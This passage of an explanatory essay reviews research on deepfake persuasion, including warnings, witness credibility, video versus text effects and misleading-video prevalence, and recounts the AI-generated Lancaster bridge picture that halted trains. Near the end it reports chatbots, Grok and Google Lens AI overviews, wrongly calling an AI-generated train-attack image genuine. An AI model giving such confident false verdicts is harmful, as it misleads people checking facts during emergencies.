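People counted as believing that the video was a deepfake may still have some doubt, because that group seems to have included anyone who answered "maybe". Someone who is only 60% sure that a confession is fake has reason to remain suspicious of the man shown confessing.

The fictional setting may also have affected the results. Carter exists only in the researchers' story, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as viewers of a crime film conclude that a character is guilty although they know he is an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

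Research on corrections in general offers another explanation. It finds that false information often keeps influencing people after they accept that it was false. A correction can leave a gap in their mental account of an event, and if nobody offers an alternative to fill it, they may go on using the false explanation.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, suggest that such a gap explains their results. In two experiments with 1,250 British residents each, participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver, half of them after reading a warning that the video was probably fake. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but they stayed well above the ratings from participants who saw no video. The story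 offered no other suspect. If the explanation is right, a warning that also named the real driver should work better, but neither experiment included one.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether an unreliable witness would make the warning more effective. One version of the video introduced the witness as a respected doctor, and another as a publicity-seeker with old fraud convictions. The warning reduced the video's influence less when viewers heard about the convictions, partly because that version was already less convincing. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half the influence that the video had with a respected witness and no warning. The witness's reputation should not matter to someone who knows that she never said the words, and it did matter less to people who had seen the warning.

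In the other experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Participants were less likely to think the version with the Indian accent was a deepfake, and they gave the politician higher guilt ratings in that version. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to make the witness less believable. Participants may have noticed oddities in the artificial voice more easily when the accent was familiar.

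A deepfake's influence could also grow over time if people remember its message but forget why they dismissed it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Ching and colleagues found that none of the 22 deepfake studies they reviewed, all published by April 2024, had followed up with participants later, so nobody knew whether deepfakes have this effect.

### Is synthetic video unusually persuasive?

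One view is that video persuades people in a way text can't, and that AI now lets anyone use this power. The best evidence for this concerns reputations. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Ching and colleagues describe two experiments in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text.

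Other research suggests that AI video has little advantage over older forms of deception. Four of the six studies in the review that compared deepfakes with text or photographs found no advantage in credibility or in creating false memories. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that a made-up scandal was no more deceptive as a deepfake video than as audio or text. Their deepfakes did make viewers think worse of the target, but Washington University in St. Louis reports that other kinds of fake news and negative campaign advertisements had similar effects.

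Dan's result and that of Barari and colleagues may both be right, because a video may do more damage when it is the viewer's first impression of someone. According to Weikmann and colleagues, Dan used a fictitious politician, whereas Barari and colleagues used Elizabeth Warren, about whom many Americans had already made up their minds. Dan's cheapfake also did reputational damage, which suggests that the advantage came from video in general, not from AI.

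Newer experiments have had mixed results on whether synthetic video can match real footage. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated a message as somewhat less credible when AI had produced both the pictures and the narration (5.64, compared with 6.18 for the original video). KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes scored as high as real videos or higher. Neither comparison shows whether AI video persuades people more than the same claim in writing.

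The total influence of a kind of fake also depends on how common it is:

total influence = number of items × views per item × effect per view

Persuasion experiments measure only the effect per view, but total harm also depends on how many misleading videos there are and how often each is viewed. Among the misleading videos that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, authentic footage in a false context was about six times as common as AI-generated footage. If videos of both kinds were viewed equally often, the AI-generated ones would need about six times the effect per view to do as much harm in total. In the von der Leyen experiment, the deepfake raised belief in the claim by 0.54 points, about 1.4 times the 0.40-point increase from the false caption on the authentic clip. Both increases are uncertain, and the caption's could be due to chance, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the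 deepfake was six times as effective.

That calculation may soon be out of date, because AI-generated videos are becoming more common and harder to recognise. In Liang, Ma and colleagues' *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies that AI tools had generated from the first frame of real footage. They recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers took 633 of the generated clips for real. More people will mistake better fakes for recordings, but this may not greatly change how many believe the claims the videos make if a written rumour already deceives about as many people as a video does.

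AI-generated videos also often circulate with false captions. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, note that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive. A clip that wasn't meant to deceive can still mislead people when someone reposts it with a new caption. In October 2025, an Instagram account that openly labelled itself as AI posted a video of a hurricane seen from a plane. Eleven months later, people shared it as footage of Hurricane Polo, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Labeled Eye Of Hurricane Polo Is AI-Generated* (2026). Lead Stories also found earlier, AI-labelled copies of a video showing a ship under a giant wave, which it checked in October 2026, and of one showing waves hitting a South African bay, which it checked that November.

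### The Lancaster bridge picture

The fake picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster shows how a picture can make people act without anyone having to believe it. An earthquake of magnitude 3.3 shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District on the evening of 3 December 2025, and the picture appeared on social media soon after. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) describes a brick viaduct at night with part of a wall missing, rubble on the ground and a large hole near a house. In the formula's terms, the picture was strong evidence, because a genuine photograph like it would have proved that the bridge was unsafe. The earthquake also gave people a reason to expect damage.

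Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge, and 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the line stayed closed for about an hour and a half.

Misbar writes that Network Rail fell for the hoax. But the transport minister Lord Hendy told Parliament, in remarks reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail had treated the picture "like any unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases it stops trains and sends staff to inspect, while checking the report against other evidence, such as drivers' reports, security cameras and sensors on the structure. We can't tell from the delays which account is right, because a cautious railway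 would have stopped the trains whether it believed the picture or just couldn't rule it out. Nobody measured how many people on social media were convinced.

The engineers inspected the bridge and settled whether it was damaged, so they didn't need to know whether the picture was an AI-edited photograph, as PetaPixel calls it, or an AI-generated image, as Lord Hendy does. A genuine photograph of another broken bridge could also have stopped the trains.

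A similar hoax in Australia was disproved in the same way. *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake* (Wise, 2025) reports that a picture of a ruined bridge spread in Queensland after an earthquake in August 2025. A flood-monitoring webcam showed the bridge still standing, and the local council confirmed it.

Examining the Lancaster picture itself gave weaker evidence. A BBC journalist ran it through an AI chatbot, which marked places that might have been manipulated, according to GDN Online. This correctly suggested that the picture was fake, but such tools can also label fakes as real. After a real attack on a train near Huntingdon a month earlier, people who asked the chatbot Grok about an AI-generated image of an injured passenger got the answer that it "appears to be a genuine photo". Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon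 train attack* (2025) adds that Google Lens wrongly described the same image as a still from a BBC news report.
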